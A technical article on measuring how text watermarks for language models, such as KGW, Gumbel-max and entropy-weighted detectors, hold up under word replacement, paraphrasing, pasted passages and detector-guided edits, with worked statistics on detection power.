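1. Fix the threshold first and keep it for every edited version. Kim, An and Han (2026), in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands*, set theirs on 600 unwatermarked answers from the model under test. They scored each answer with 100 keys, which gave 60,000 results. Using the model's own answers brought its bad habits into the calibration, since 19% of them contained a repetition loop. For short texts, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found in their follow-up that a false positive rate of 0.1% required a threshold nearer 4 than the theoretical 3.09.

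2. Measure power on the unedited texts. With a KGW-style watermark for diffusion models and a delta of 2, Kim and colleagues detected 51.3% of answers at a false positive rate of 1% and 24.8% at 0.1%, before anyone had edited a word. A tester who scored only edited versions would blame the editing for those misses. A set-up error can look the same. When the *ByteMark* tests scored KGW text with another model's tokenizer, power at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.6% to under 2%.

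3. Edit watermarked and unwatermarked texts in the same way. Editing cannot add a watermark to text whose editor does not know the key, but it can shorten the text or make it more repetitive, and both affect the false positive rate. The follow-up on KGW skipped this step and compared edited watermarked texts with unedited human ones.

4. Compare each edited text with its original, token by token. The tester has both versions and can therefore count the surviving fraction directly. If the z-score has fallen by more than the surviving fraction and the new length predict, the edits probably hit the places where the watermark was strongest.

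5. Check that the meaning has survived. Deleting everything removes any watermark, so a loss of power matters only if the edited text could still serve its purpose. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used P-SP, an automatic similarity score on which 0.7 or more counts as an expert paraphrase. Human readers should check a sample too.

6. Report power for each combination of length and edit rate. Scoring the first 100, 200 and 400 tokens of every edited text gives the figures by length without further generation. With 500 texts, a measured power of 80% is accurate to about 3.5 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. If the editing shortens the texts, few will reach the longest lengths, and those figures will be less certain.

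### Why the AUC hides the loss

Suppose that edited watermarked texts have an average z-score of 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2, while unwatermarked texts average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is then 0.987, but at a threshold of 4 the detector catches only 34% of the edited texts. Lowering the threshold to 2.33 would raise that share to 84%, but the detector would then flag one unwatermarked text in 100 instead of one in 30,000.

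Editing might lower the average z-score of watermarked texts from 8 to 3.5. This drop takes the average below the detection threshold but barely changes the AUC, because almost all unwatermarked texts score below 3.5.

### Replacing, deleting and inserting words

Results in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' first paper show this difference. They generated about 490 watermarked texts of 200 tokens each with OPT-1.3B, using a gamma of 0.5 and a delta of 2. They then used the language model T5-Large to replace words at random positions, setting the number of replacements to a fixed percentage of the text's length. At 10%, the AUC fell by only 0.01, but power fell from 98.4% to 81.9% at a threshold of 4 and from 97.7% to 57.7% at a threshold of 5.

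The fourth column below gives the estimated rate of independent random substitutions that would produce about the same power, assuming the unedited scores average 8.4 with a standard deviation of 1.9.

| Replacements | Power at threshold 4 | Power at threshold 5 | Equivalent random substitutions | Power at threshold 4, eight beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 97.7% | 0% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 81.9% | 57.7% | about 20% | 83.4% |
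| 30% | 35.3% | 12.7% | about 35% | 65.2% |
| 50% | 9.4% | 2.9% | about 45% | 46.4% |
| 70% | 3.9% | 1.2% | about 50% | 29.9% |

Replacing a small share of the text weakened the watermark more than the formula predicts, while replacing a large share weakened it less. One reason for the greater damage at 10% is that T5 replaced whole words, sometimes with several new ones. Replacing a word of two or three tokens removes more watermarked positions than replacing a single token, as the formula assumes.

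The 70% replacement setting must have changed fewer than 70% of the tokens. Even if beam search had made every token green, randomly replacing 70% of them would leave an average z-score of 1.3, and under 1% of texts would exceed the threshold. But 30% exceeded it. The procedure picked words at random and counted each successful replacement, so it could count the same word more than once. If every word was equally likely to be picked each time, replacements equal to 70% of the word count would change only about half of the words.

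The test shows what happens when a smaller model swaps words without regard to the rest of the text, so it is weaker evidence about careful editing. At 30% replacements, perplexity had tripled, and the paper reports no separate check of whether the edits preserved meaning.

Random deletions and insertions weaken detection less. The *ByteMark* tests of October 2026 used KGW with a gamma of 0.25 and a delta of 2 on texts of about 200 tokens from three small models. Deleting each word with a probability of 15% left an AUC of at least 0.9985, and inserting 15% random tokens left an AUC of at least 0.9992. These results fit the formula, which implies that either edit should lower the z-score by only about a fifth with LeftHash. A strong watermark can lose that much and still score well above human text.

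These AUCs were so close to 1 before editing that any difference would be hard to see. The paper states that a high AUC after editing does not imply high power at the threshold set on unedited text, and it gives no power figures for the edited versions. Random deletions and insertions also produce broken sentences, which few people would publish.

### Rewriting by another language model

The watermark can remain detectable even after a paraphraser rewrites every sentence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested this in a follow-up paper, using text from LLaMA-7B with LeftHash, a gamma of 0.25 and a delta of 2. They paraphrased it with two models, GPT-3.5 (which then powered ChatGPT) and Dipper, an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model. The AUC on unedited text was above 0.999. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 for texts of about 200 tokens, and by less than 0.1 for originals of 600 tokens.

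The signal survived because the paraphrasers reused phrases such as names, technical terms and stock expressions, which are hard to replace. A paraphraser that chose every token independently of the original text would bring the average z-score to zero and the AUC to 0.5.

Shortening a text makes its watermark harder to detect. GPT-3.5 tended to summarise long inputs and cut the 600-token texts to about 300 tokens, while Dipper cut them to about 500. Halving the length alone lowers the expected z-score by 29%, so a comparison with the random-substitution formula needs to account for lost length as well as changed words.

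A detector with an AUC above 0.9 can still miss most rewritten texts. If both groups of scores had a standard deviation of 1, an AUC of 0.9 would mean that rewritten texts had an average z-score of only 1.8. The detector would catch about 30% of them at a false positive rate of 1%, and between 1% and 2% at a z-score threshold of 4.

The 2026 results are similar. In the *ByteMark* tests, three models rewrote texts of about 200 tokens from Pythia-1.4B: the small paraphraser Parrot, Dipper with different settings, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model told to keep the facts and the approximate length. The same tests included SynthID:

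| Rewriter | AUC with KGW | AUC with SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9998 | 0.9995 |
| Parrot | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.899 | 0.792 |
| Dipper | 0.864 | 0.704 |

Under the same assumption about the standard deviations, the three KGW results after rewriting imply that the detector would catch about 71%, 30% and 22% of the rewritten texts at a false positive rate of 1%. At a threshold of 4, it would catch about 13%, 1% and 1%. A wider spread among the rewritten texts would raise the estimates at this threshold, but most texts would probably still fall below 4.

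The two stronger rewriters weakened KGW less than SynthID, but the comparison did not control for how much each watermark affected text quality.

None of these rewriters is close to the best models of late 2026. A stronger model might find fresh wording more easily, or it might keep more of the original because it was told to preserve every detail. An operator therefore has to measure the detector's power on text rewritten by a current frontier model. The test should include the kind of request real users make, such as "make this more formal", as well as a request for a full paraphrase.

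The type of text also affects detection. The follow-up repeated the paraphrase tests with three generating models on several collections of text. Code and legal documents had weaker watermarks before paraphrasing, and their AUCs afterward were correspondingly lower. Detection worked about as well on medical abstracts as on news. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, had the weakest watermark of the three models on every collection.

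The same tests partly confirm the calculations about context width. With wider contexts, the additive method suffered most under paraphrasing by GPT-3.5, while the skip and minimum methods held up better. The random-substitution formula favours narrower contexts, but SelfHash with the minimum method and a width of 4 did better than LeftHash with a width of 1. This is probably because paraphrasers reorder words, and the minimum method gives the same green list when the context tokens change places. The formula doesn't account for reordering. The tests also held gamma and delta constant rather than the starting z-score, so SelfHash may have started with a higher one.

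### Watermarked passages in a human text

If someone pastes watermarked paragraphs from a chatbot into their own essay, and those paragraphs make up a quarter of the finished document, the surviving fraction is about 0.25, however good the watermark is.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues inserted one or three watermarked passages into human text, so that watermarked text made up 25% or 10% of the result. The paper reports conflicting AUCs for the 25% case. Its introduction gives an AUC above 0.95 when 150 of 600 tokens were watermarked, but its results section gives one below 0.85 at 600 tokens and below 0.7 at 200.

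The higher figure fits the formula better. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, an AUC above 0.999 on unedited texts of 200 tokens implies a per-token signal of at least 0.31. A quarter of that signal over 600 tokens gives an average z-score of at least 1.9 and an AUC of at least about 0.91. At 200 tokens, the same calculation gives an AUC of at least 0.78, which is also above the figure in the results section.

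Whichever figure is right, the experiment kept the watermarked share fixed, so longer documents also contained more watermarked text and became easier to detect. A real document may instead contain one pasted passage of fixed length, which becomes harder to detect as the rest of the document grows. For example, a 150-token passage with a signal of 0.5 has an expected z-score of 6.1 by itself, 3.1 in a document of 600 tokens and 1.5 in one of 2,400. A test of pasted text should therefore vary the length of the passage and of the document separately. Scoring rules such as WinMax, which finds the highest-scoring stretch of text, suit this case better than one count over the whole document.

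### Rewriting by people

In the follow-up, 14 graduate students in computer science also rewrote watermarked answers by hand. They were told to keep the meaning and length but change the text enough that the detector would miss it. They could use a dictionary or thesaurus but no AI tools, and were asked to spend at most ten minutes on each passage. The three most successful writers each won a $100 gift card. P-SP scores were well above 0.7, so by that measure the rewrites preserved the meaning.

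Human writers removed more of the watermark than GPT-3.5 or Dipper did. On average, their rewritten text reached a z-score of 4 after about 800 tokens, or 500 words. Two writers left enough of the watermark intact that about 250 tokens were enough. Another rewrote so thoroughly, and submitted so little text, that the detector never confidently detected the watermark.

The 800-token figure applies to all the passages one person rewrote, joined together. A z-score of 4 after 800 tokens means a per-token signal of 0.14, or 31% green tokens instead of the 25% expected by chance. With that signal, a single 250-token answer would have an average z-score of only 2.2, and the detector would catch about one such answer in 20. A teacher with one short essay from each student therefore cannot rely on the 800-token result.

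The watermark in this study was also unusually strong. Vicuna wrote the answers with a delta of 4, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues selected 60 of more than 2,700 answers that were longer than 200 tokens and had z-scores above 9. They chose strong examples so that they could measure how much rewriting weakened the watermark, but this makes the final scores higher than a typical operator would see. If the starting signal were half as strong, detecting the watermark after the same rewriting would require about 3,200 tokens instead of 800.

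The change in signal applies more widely than the final score. A 250-token answer with a z-score of 9 has a signal of 0.57, so the writers kept about a quarter of it. With LeftHash, random substitution would have to replace half of all tokens to weaken the signal as much. That is plausible for someone who is trying to change everything but still needs many of the original terms. Editors who only want to improve a text would presumably keep much more of the signal, but the study did not measure that. Its 14 writers all came from one department, so it can give only a rough idea of how much people differ.

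### Edits chosen with access to the detector

Li tested the opposite extreme in October 2026. Software with full access to the detector looked for the edits that would lower its score most. The texts came from 128 prompts and three keys, with a limit of 200 tokens and a delta of 1. Li compared LeftHash-style KGW with Unigram, the scheme with one fixed list:

| Model and watermark | AUC, unedited | AUC, 5% of words edited | AUC, 30% of words edited |
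|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, KGW | 0.857 | 0.237 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-8B, Unigram | 0.799 | 0.374 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, KGW | 0.894 | 0.336 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Unigram | 0.857 | 0.461 | 0.005 |

An AUC of zero means that every edited text scored below every unwatermarked one. Random editing cannot do this, because it leaves the average z-score at zero or above. Edits chosen with knowledge of the score can give a text a higher share of red-list tokens than human writing has. With LeftHash, replacing a random 5% of tokens would lower the z-score by about 10%. The AUC for Qwen3-8B would then fall from 0.857 to about 0.83, compared with the 0.237 in the table.

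The fixed list, where each edit affects fewer positions, held up better at a 5% edit rate on both models, although its AUC was lower before editing. At a 30% edit rate, the difference no longer mattered.

These figures don't predict the effect of normal revision, because the watermark was weak from the start and the search for edits didn't have to keep the text readable. Even the 5% edits raised perplexity substantially. The results do matter when deciding who may use the detector, since anyone who can score many versions of the same text has some of the information that Li's software had. Li also tested EXP-edit, a rival scheme designed to withstand edits, and found an AUC of 0.474 on its unedited text. That is no better than chance, so Li rightly drew no conclusion from the even lower score after editing.

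## How much of the loss comes from weighting every token equally

KGW's detector counts every green token equally. After editing, some positions still carry the watermark, while others have random colours and add only noise to the score. Equal weighting is therefore an obvious possible cause of the lower z-score. Comparing the plain count with the best possible set of weights shows how much of the loss equal weighting can explain.

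### The green count as a weighted sum

Suppose the detector gives each position its own weight w. Let x be 1 if the token there is green and 0 if it is red. Without a watermark, the sum of w(x − gamma) averages zero and has a variance of gamma(1 − gamma) times the sum of the squared weights. The z-score is therefore

z = sum of w(x − gamma) / sqrt(gamma(1 − gamma) × sum of w²)

Setting every weight to 1 gives KGW's usual formula. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* uses the same weighted score, with weights that depend on entropy.

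If d is the per-token signal at each position, the average score of a watermarked text is

expected z = sum(w d) / sqrt(sum(w²))

Doubling all the weights changes nothing, so only their relative sizes matter. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, sum(w d) is at most sqrt(sum(w²)) × sqrt(sum(d²)). The expected z-score therefore cannot exceed sqrt(sum(d²)), and it reaches that maximum when the weights are proportional to d. Equal weights achieve this fraction of the maximum:

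mean(d) / root-mean-square(d)

Equal weights reach the maximum when every position has the same signal, and they reach a smaller fraction of it as the signal becomes more uneven. If half the positions have a signal of 0.6 and the other half have none, the mean is 0.30 and the root mean square is 0.42, so equal weights reach 0.30/0.42, or 71%, of the maximum.

### What a list of the surviving positions would save

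Editing makes the signal uneven across positions. If every position starts with the same signal d and a fraction s of them survive editing, the mean signal falls to s × d, but the root mean square falls only to sqrt(s) × d. Counting every token equally therefore keeps a fraction s of the original z-score. A detector with an exact list of the surviving positions could count only those and keep a fraction sqrt(s).

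Take the earlier example of 200 tokens, 80% of them green, with LeftHash and a gamma of 0.5. If an editor replaces 40% of the tokens at random, s is 0.36. The expected z-score falls from 8.5 to 3.1 with the plain count, but only to 5.1 with the list. The table gives an original calculation from these formulas, not the results of a published experiment:

| Tokens replaced | Surviving fraction | Expected z, plain count | Expected z, list of survivors | Share of the loss due to equal weighting |
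|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 8.5 | 8.5 | – |
| 10% | 0.81 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 47% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 44% |
| 40% | 0.36 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 38% |
| 60% | 0.16 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 29% |

The last column equals sqrt(s) / (1 + sqrt(s)), which is always below one half, so no weighting can restore most of the lost signal. The part that weighting can restore still matters a great deal near the threshold. With 40% of the tokens replaced, the plain count detects about 17% of the texts at a threshold of 4, and using the list would raise that to over 90%.

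Part of the unrecoverable loss comes from green lists that depend on neighbouring tokens. With the same 40% of tokens replaced, the expected z-scores are:

| Detector | Fixed list | LeftHash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| List of survivors | 6.6 | 5.1 |

If both watermarks start equally strong, switching from LeftHash to a fixed list helps the plain count exactly as much as giving the LeftHash detector a list of the surviving tokens would. This holds at any rate of random substitution.

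A list of the tokens that survived editing gives only a theoretical upper bound on how well a detector could do. Making the list requires the original text, and anyone who has that can compare the two versions instead of running the detector.

### When the green count is the best possible test

*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* leaves green lists out of its experiments on the grounds that only the number of green tokens is informative, not the order of the colours. If that is right, a real detector loses nothing by weighting every token equally.

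The likelihood ratio shows when the argument holds. It compares how probable the observed colours are with an edited watermark and with no watermark. Suppose all tokens start with the same chance mu of being green, and edits destroy the signal at random, independent positions. Every token then has the same chance of being green:

q = gamma + s(mu − gamma)

For a text with G green tokens out of T, the likelihood ratio is

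(q / gamma)^G × ((1 − q) / (1 − gamma))^(T − G)

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate has more power than one that flags the texts with the highest likelihood ratios. If q is greater than gamma, this ratio rises with every additional green token, so ranking texts by likelihood ratio is the same as ranking them by green count.

In the 40% example, q is 0.608. Each green token multiplies the ratio by 1.22 and each red one by 0.78, compared with 1.6 and 0.4 before editing. Each token gives weaker evidence, but a text with more green tokens still ranks above one of the same length with fewer, so the detector doesn't need to know s or mu to apply the best test.

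The detector cannot work out the surviving fraction of the watermark, s, from the token colours. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* that s is not identifiable for a green-list watermark, meaning that different values of s can produce exactly the same data. A text with 60.8% green tokens might have had 80% before heavy editing, or it might be the unedited output of a weak watermark.

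Equal weighting appears to lose detection power compared with a detector that has a list of the tokens that survived editing, but it is optimal when the detector has only the token colours and no information about where the edits are. Better weights need extra information, which could come from the entropy at each position or from how the edits cluster.

### Uneven entropy

Suppose half the tokens in a text have a 90% chance of being green and the other half have a 60% chance. If the detector has no information about which half a token belongs to, each token has a 75% chance and the plain count is still best. KGW's standard detector lacks this information because it doesn't run the language model. A detector that does run the model can estimate which group each token belongs to and weight the groups differently.

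The likelihood ratio gives each position the weight log(q(1 − gamma) / (gamma(1 − q))), where q is that position's own chance of green. This weight is nearly proportional to the signal d when d is small, but grows faster than d when d is large. At a gamma of 0.5, a position with a 90% chance of green has four times the signal of one with a 60% chance, but gets 5.4 times the weight.

In predictable text, equal weighting can lose more than half of the attainable z-score before anyone edits the text. The entropy paper models such text with a distribution in which most positions have almost the minimum spike entropy and a few have much more. With that distribution, a gamma of 0.5 and a delta of 2, KGW's lower bound on the chance of green gives an expected z-score for 200 tokens of about 1.0 with equal weights and 2.4 with ideal ones.

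Random edits multiply both scores by s, because a position's chance of survival doesn't depend on its weight, so the ratio between them stays the same. But equal weighting makes the watermark in such text weak before any editing, so fewer edits are enough to push it below the threshold.

### Damage that comes in runs

When green lists depend on neighbouring tokens, even randomly placed edits tend to damage positions in clusters. With LeftHash, one substitution damages two adjacent positions. If 40% of tokens change at random, a position has a 60% chance of being undamaged when the previous position is undamaged, but only a 22.5% chance when the previous position is damaged. The order of green and red tokens therefore carries some information that the green count leaves out.

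In practice, this is far too little to use. The colours are only indirect evidence of survival, since a damaged position is still green half the time. In the 200-token example, the correlation between neighbouring colours is about 0.03, while chance alone produces correlations of around 0.07 in a text of that length. With a context width of 4, the additive method and 10% of tokens replaced, the correlation rises only to about 0.08.

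Unequal weighting helps more when the human text comes in large blocks. If the 72 surviving positions in the example form one unbroken passage, the expected z-score for that passage alone is 5.1. But the detector has to find the passage among about 20,000 possible stretches in a 200-token text, and a Bonferroni correction for testing them all would raise the threshold from 4 to about 5.9. That correction is too strict, because overlapping stretches have similar scores, but the higher threshold needed for a search can still cancel much of the gain. Searching helps most in long documents, where a passage can have a high z-score while the surrounding text lowers the score for the whole document.

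### Watermarks with graded scores

Some watermarks give each token a score on a scale instead of a colour. In Scott Aaronson's Gumbel-max watermark, the key assigns every token in the vocabulary a random number between 0 and 1 at each step. The model's choice depends on these numbers and its own probabilities, so it tends to pick tokens with high numbers. The detector looks up each token's number in the text. These numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the text has no watermark, whereas many are close to 1 if it has one.

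In *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) give a general way to compare detectors for such schemes. They start from a pivotal statistic, a score for each token whose distribution without a watermark is known whatever the text is, so the false positive rate can be set without the model's probabilities. A token's colour in KGW and its number in Gumbel-max are both pivotal statistics. They rank detectors by how quickly the share of missed texts shrinks as texts get longer, in the worst case among models that never give any token more than a set probability. Aaronson's rule, which sums −log(1 − y) over all the numbers y, is relatively inefficient by this measure, and they derive a better function to sum.

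That analysis assumes unedited text, and edits change which function is best. Suppose ten tokens are equally likely at a position. A number of 0.99 is 9.1 times as likely with an intact watermark as without one, and a number of 0.5 is only 0.02 times as likely. The product is 0.18, so a text with one of each is evidence against an unedited watermark. If only 36% of positions survive editing, the factors become 3.9 and 0.65, and their product of 2.5 is evidence for a watermark. A low number is now only weak evidence against a watermark, because the token may be an edit. A very high number is still strong evidence for one and suggests that its position survived.

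This lets a detector benefit from graded scores without knowing where the edits are. It can't do this with colours, because they don't distinguish one green token from another.

The same authors built a test for edited text on this idea, called Tr-GoF, for "truncated goodness of fit". Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, compare the whole distribution of the numbers with the even spread expected by chance:

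1. The detector converts each number y into a p-value, 1 − y, and sorts the p-values.
2. For every possible cut-off r, it compares the share of p-values below r with r itself, the share expected without a watermark.
3. It takes the largest excess, on a scale that allows for chance variation. It leaves out the most extreme p-values, which would make the result unstable.
4. It flags the text if this excess is above a threshold set by simulation.

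One version of the test measures excess as half the squared z-score. It works like computing KGW's z-score for every possible green-list fraction and keeping the highest, although an actual KGW text has only one fraction to try.

Li, Ruan and colleagues prove that Tr-GoF can succeed where adding up scores fails. In their model, as the number of tokens n grows, the fraction of tokens that still carry the watermark shrinks like n^(−p), and the combined probability of all tokens except the most likely one shrinks like n^(−q). A larger p means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable text. Tr-GoF's errors vanish as n grows if q + 2p is below 1, and no test based on these scores can succeed if it is above 1. Almost any fixed sum of scores works only when q + p is below 1/2.

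For example, when p is 0.2 and q is 0.4, Tr-GoF eventually succeeds and the sum-based tests fail. At 10,000 tokens, those values mean that roughly 16% of the signal survives and the likeliest token has a probability of about 97.5%. If predictability stays constant as the text gets longer, q is zero and both tests succeed when p < 1/2. By this criterion, the sum-based tests fall behind only when the text is very predictable. Even without edits, when p is zero, they succeed only for q below 1/2, while Tr-GoF succeeds for any q below 1.

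The measured gains are smaller. Li, Ruan and colleagues had OPT-1.3B recite or write 100 poems and measured what share of the tokens could be randomly replaced before detection failed. For recited poems, the average limit was 39.5% with the best version of Tr-GoF and 38.0% with Aaronson's sum. For new poems, it was 38.9% and 38.6%. The function designed for the worst case in unedited text did worse than Aaronson's, with a limit of at most 33.9% for recited poems.

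Tr-GoF helped more with predictable output. On unedited 400-token texts generated at a temperature of 0.1, it missed about 30%, compared with about 60% for the sums. At a temperature of 0.7, Aaronson's sum was slightly better on randomly edited text.

The broader goodness-of-fit study points the same way. It compared eight tests of this kind with the best available sum on 250 to 300 tokens of web text at a temperature of 1. With 20% of words changed and a false positive rate of 1%, the share of missed texts was:

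| Watermark and edit | Best sum | Best of the eight tests | Worst of the eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, deletions | 0.5% | 0.4% | 8.1% |
| Gumbel-max, synonyms | 0.5% | 0.5% | 6.8% |
| SynthID, deletions | 6.0% | 6.1% | 24.4% |
| SynthID, synonyms | 5.5% | 5.1% | 21.9% |

Even the best of the eight tests barely differs from the sum, and choosing it after seeing the results overstates its performance. The study found larger gains on unedited text at a temperature of 0.3, where one test cut the share of 400-token Gumbel-max texts missed from 15.1% to 2.9%. Some of that gain came from repeated phrases, which distort the distribution of scores. When the study removed the repeats, the tests lost some power and were only comparable to the sums. A detector that skips repeats to protect human authors should therefore gain less from these tests.

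Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee explain more generally when a sum is good enough. For OpenAI's textGrain, which uses a table of keyed random values, they prove that the sum detects the watermark wherever any test of the scores can, as long as the number of columns in the table stays fixed. In that case, the evidence is spread across the whole range of scores. If the number of columns grows with the text and the watermark influences word choice strongly enough, the evidence can collect in a small group of very high scores, and summing dilutes it. Even with a fixed number of columns, the sum's miss rate falls more slowly than the best test's as the text gets longer.

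A modified green-list watermark can also provide graded scores. *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) uses a keyed random number at each position and examines the numbers attached to the green tokens. These numbers average one half in unwatermarked text and less in watermarked text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee report that this scheme's theoretical limits have the same form as Gumbel-max's, so the scheme's sum test also misses some detectable texts. The operator has to change how the model generates text to get these graded scores, because a new detector cannot extract them from ordinary KGW output.

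Graded scores also make it easier to use clustering. In *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assembled a 5,454-token report from excerpts of a real outage review and three passages by Qwen3.5-9B. The model wrote those passages with a Gumbel-max watermark, then lightly revised them with the watermark off. The paper's method uses neighbouring scores to estimate how likely each token is to lie in a watermarked passage, and weights the token by that probability. The median weight was 0.995 inside the three passages and 0.006 outside.

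This map made surprisingly little difference for the document as a whole. With the weights, the method established at 95% confidence that at least 15.9% of the tokens kept their signal, compared with 14.8% without them. The true figure was 36.8%. In simulated documents of 1,024 tokens with two watermarked passages of 128 tokens each, the weights raised the number of detections from 94 to 96 out of 100. That difference could be due to chance, and the baseline of 94 left little room for improvement. The weights helped far more in locating the signal. In the best 256-token window, they raised the average number of watermarked tokens the method could confirm from 1.4 to 26.7.

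He and colleagues avoid false alarms by learning the weights from how far each score lies from its midpoint and keeping the direction for the test. Green-list colours don't allow this separation. At a gamma of 0.5, green and red are equally far from the midpoint, so the distances can't be used to locate the watermark. A KGW detector would have to use the same colours both to find the watermarked passages and to test them, so it would need a higher threshold to avoid false alarms.

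### Do people edit where many words would fit?

All these comparisons of sums and goodness-of-fit tests under random edits assume that an edit is equally likely at any position. If people mainly change words that had many alternatives, they remove the strongest signal first. Suppose a text has 100 open positions with a signal of 0.8 and 100 predictable ones with a signal of 0.2. It uses a fixed list, so each of 40 substitutions damages one position. The expected z-scores are:

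| Tokens replaced | Equal weights | Weights proportional to the original signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| 40 at random | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 40 at open positions | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| 40 at predictable positions | 6.5 | 8.1 |

When an editor replaces only the words at open positions, the score falls by 32% with equal weights and by 38% with signal-based weights. The signal-based score falls further because it depends more heavily on the words this editor changes. It is still the higher of the two, but its advantage shrinks from 17% to 7%.

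There is little evidence on how people edit model text. Li, Ruan and colleagues give an example of human editing in which "conduit" becomes "tool" and "discerning" becomes "examining" in a ChatGPT answer, while technical phrases such as "adaptive robustness" stay. This fits the idea that editors change words for which the model had other plausible options, but it is only one example. The experiments by Li, Ruan and colleagues replace words at random, as do the ordinary-edit tests in the goodness-of-fit study. The paraphrasing experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues offer indirect support, since names and technical terms tended to survive rewriting. But the model may also have had other plausible options when it first used a technical term, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not compare the entropy of the changed and unchanged words.

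There is also little data on where edits fall within a document. Li, Ruan and colleagues state that human edits often form clusters, but they do not measure this. In their paper on watermark proportions, Li, Wen and colleagues warn that their model may fail if editors revise some parts more heavily than others, such as the beginnings of paragraphs.

An operator can measure both patterns by recording the chance of a green token at each position during generation and comparing the original with versions people have edited. If r is the average signal at the surviving positions divided by the average over the whole original, the plain count keeps s × r of its z-score when the length stays the same. An r below 1 means editors favour open positions. In the example with 40 open positions replaced, s is 0.8 and r is 0.85, which gives the 32% loss. Mapping the damaged positions in the same texts would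 show whether they cluster enough to justify searching for intact passages.

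## Scoring rules that do not weight every token equally

The plain green count does not account for how much choice the model had at each position or where in the text the green tokens are concentrated. Scoring rules that use entropy, a measure of that choice, help most with code and other predictable text, while rules based on local concentrations of green tokens are most useful when someone has pasted watermarked passages into a longer document. Both kinds can score ordinary KGW text, so an operator can add them without changing how the model generates text.

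### Dropping predictable tokens

*Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) introduces SWEET (Selective WatErmarking via Entropy Thresholding), a watermarking method for computer programs. Programs are predictable and often short. The human-written solutions in the three main test sets average 57 tokens.

SWEET adds the green-list bias only where the model's entropy is above a threshold. To score a text, the detector runs the model over it, recomputes the entropy at each position, and calculates the usual z-score using only the positions where the entropy is above the threshold.

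Dropping tokens shortens the text, which lowers the z-score, but it also raises the average signal of the tokens that remain. If the detector keeps a share k of the tokens and their average signal rises from d to d_high, the expected z-score improves when

sqrt(k) × d_high > d

Scoring only a quarter of the tokens therefore raises the z-score if their average signal is more than twice the average over all tokens. Lee and colleagues prove a version of this condition for KGW's lower bound on the green count. In their tests, detection improved as they raised the entropy threshold, then got worse once too few tokens were left.

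They compared SWEET with KGW at the settings that gave each method its best detection while losing no more than about a tenth of the model's correct solutions. On HumanEval, SWEET lost only 2.4% of them. The model was StarCoder, and power is at a false positive rate of 5%:

| Test set | Solved, no watermark | Solved, KGW | Solved, SWEET | Power, KGW | Power, SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% | 32.6% | 40.2% | 83.5% |
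| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% | 33.8% | 17.8% | 59.0% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 23.9% | 23.7% | 15.2% | 38.4% |

On Java programs, SWEET had the higher AUC, but KGW detected more of the watermarked programs at this false positive rate (51.8% against 45.7%). The figures also reflect two changes, because SWEET skips predictable tokens during both generation and detection.

### Weighting each token by its entropy

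SWEET treats a token just above the threshold the same as one far above it. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* replaces the threshold with a weight for each token. Its rule, EWD, takes the spike entropy S at each position and subtracts the smallest possible value, so a token that was certain in advance gets a weight of zero:

w = S − S_min

The z-score then uses the total weight of the green tokens in place of their number:

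z = (green weight − gamma × total weight) / sqrt(gamma (1 − gamma) × sum of w²)

EWD's weights are well justified because the best weights are proportional to each token's signal, which is the amount by which its chance of being green exceeds gamma. For a gamma of 0.5 and a delta of 2, KGW's theorem guarantees that this chance is at least 0.88 × S, where S is the token's spike entropy. This bound equals gamma at the minimum spike entropy of 0.57, so the guaranteed signal is proportional to S − 0.57, which is EWD's weight.

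Suppose a model writes the code fragment "result = sum(values" as five tokens, with these invented entropies:

| Token | Colour | Spike entropy | EWD weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| result | green | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| = | red | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| sum | green | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| ( | red | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| values | green | 0.82 | 0.25 |

The plain count finds three green tokens where chance would give 2.5, so its z-score is 0.5 / 1.118 = 0.45. For EWD, the green weight is 0.75, the total weight is 0.77 and the squared weights add up to 0.1927, so the z-score is (0.75 − 0.385) / sqrt(0.25 × 0.1927) = 1.66. The two red tokens barely lower the EWD score because the model had almost no alternative to them.

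SWEET's detector would ignore the equals sign and the bracket and count three green tokens out of three, for a z-score of 1.73. If "sum" were red, SWEET's score would fall to 0.58 and EWD's to 0.75. EWD's would be higher because it gives less weight to "sum", the least flexible of the three words.

The EWD paper models predictable text with an average spike entropy of 0.608. At a z-score threshold of 2, the plain count would miss 84% of watermarked 200-token texts in this model, while SWEET's detector would miss 42% and EWD would miss 33%. SWEET's detector would count only 24 of the 200 tokens. A threshold of 2 is far too low for accusing anyone, since it flags 2.3% of human texts. Under the same assumptions, reaching an average z-score of 4 would take about 3,200 tokens with the plain count and 570 with EWD.

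Unequal weights also make the score depend on fewer tokens. In that model of predictable text, EWD's score varies by chance as if it came from about 40 equally weighted tokens instead of 200. The normal approximation is less accurate for so few tokens, and the exact binomial test does not apply to a weighted sum.

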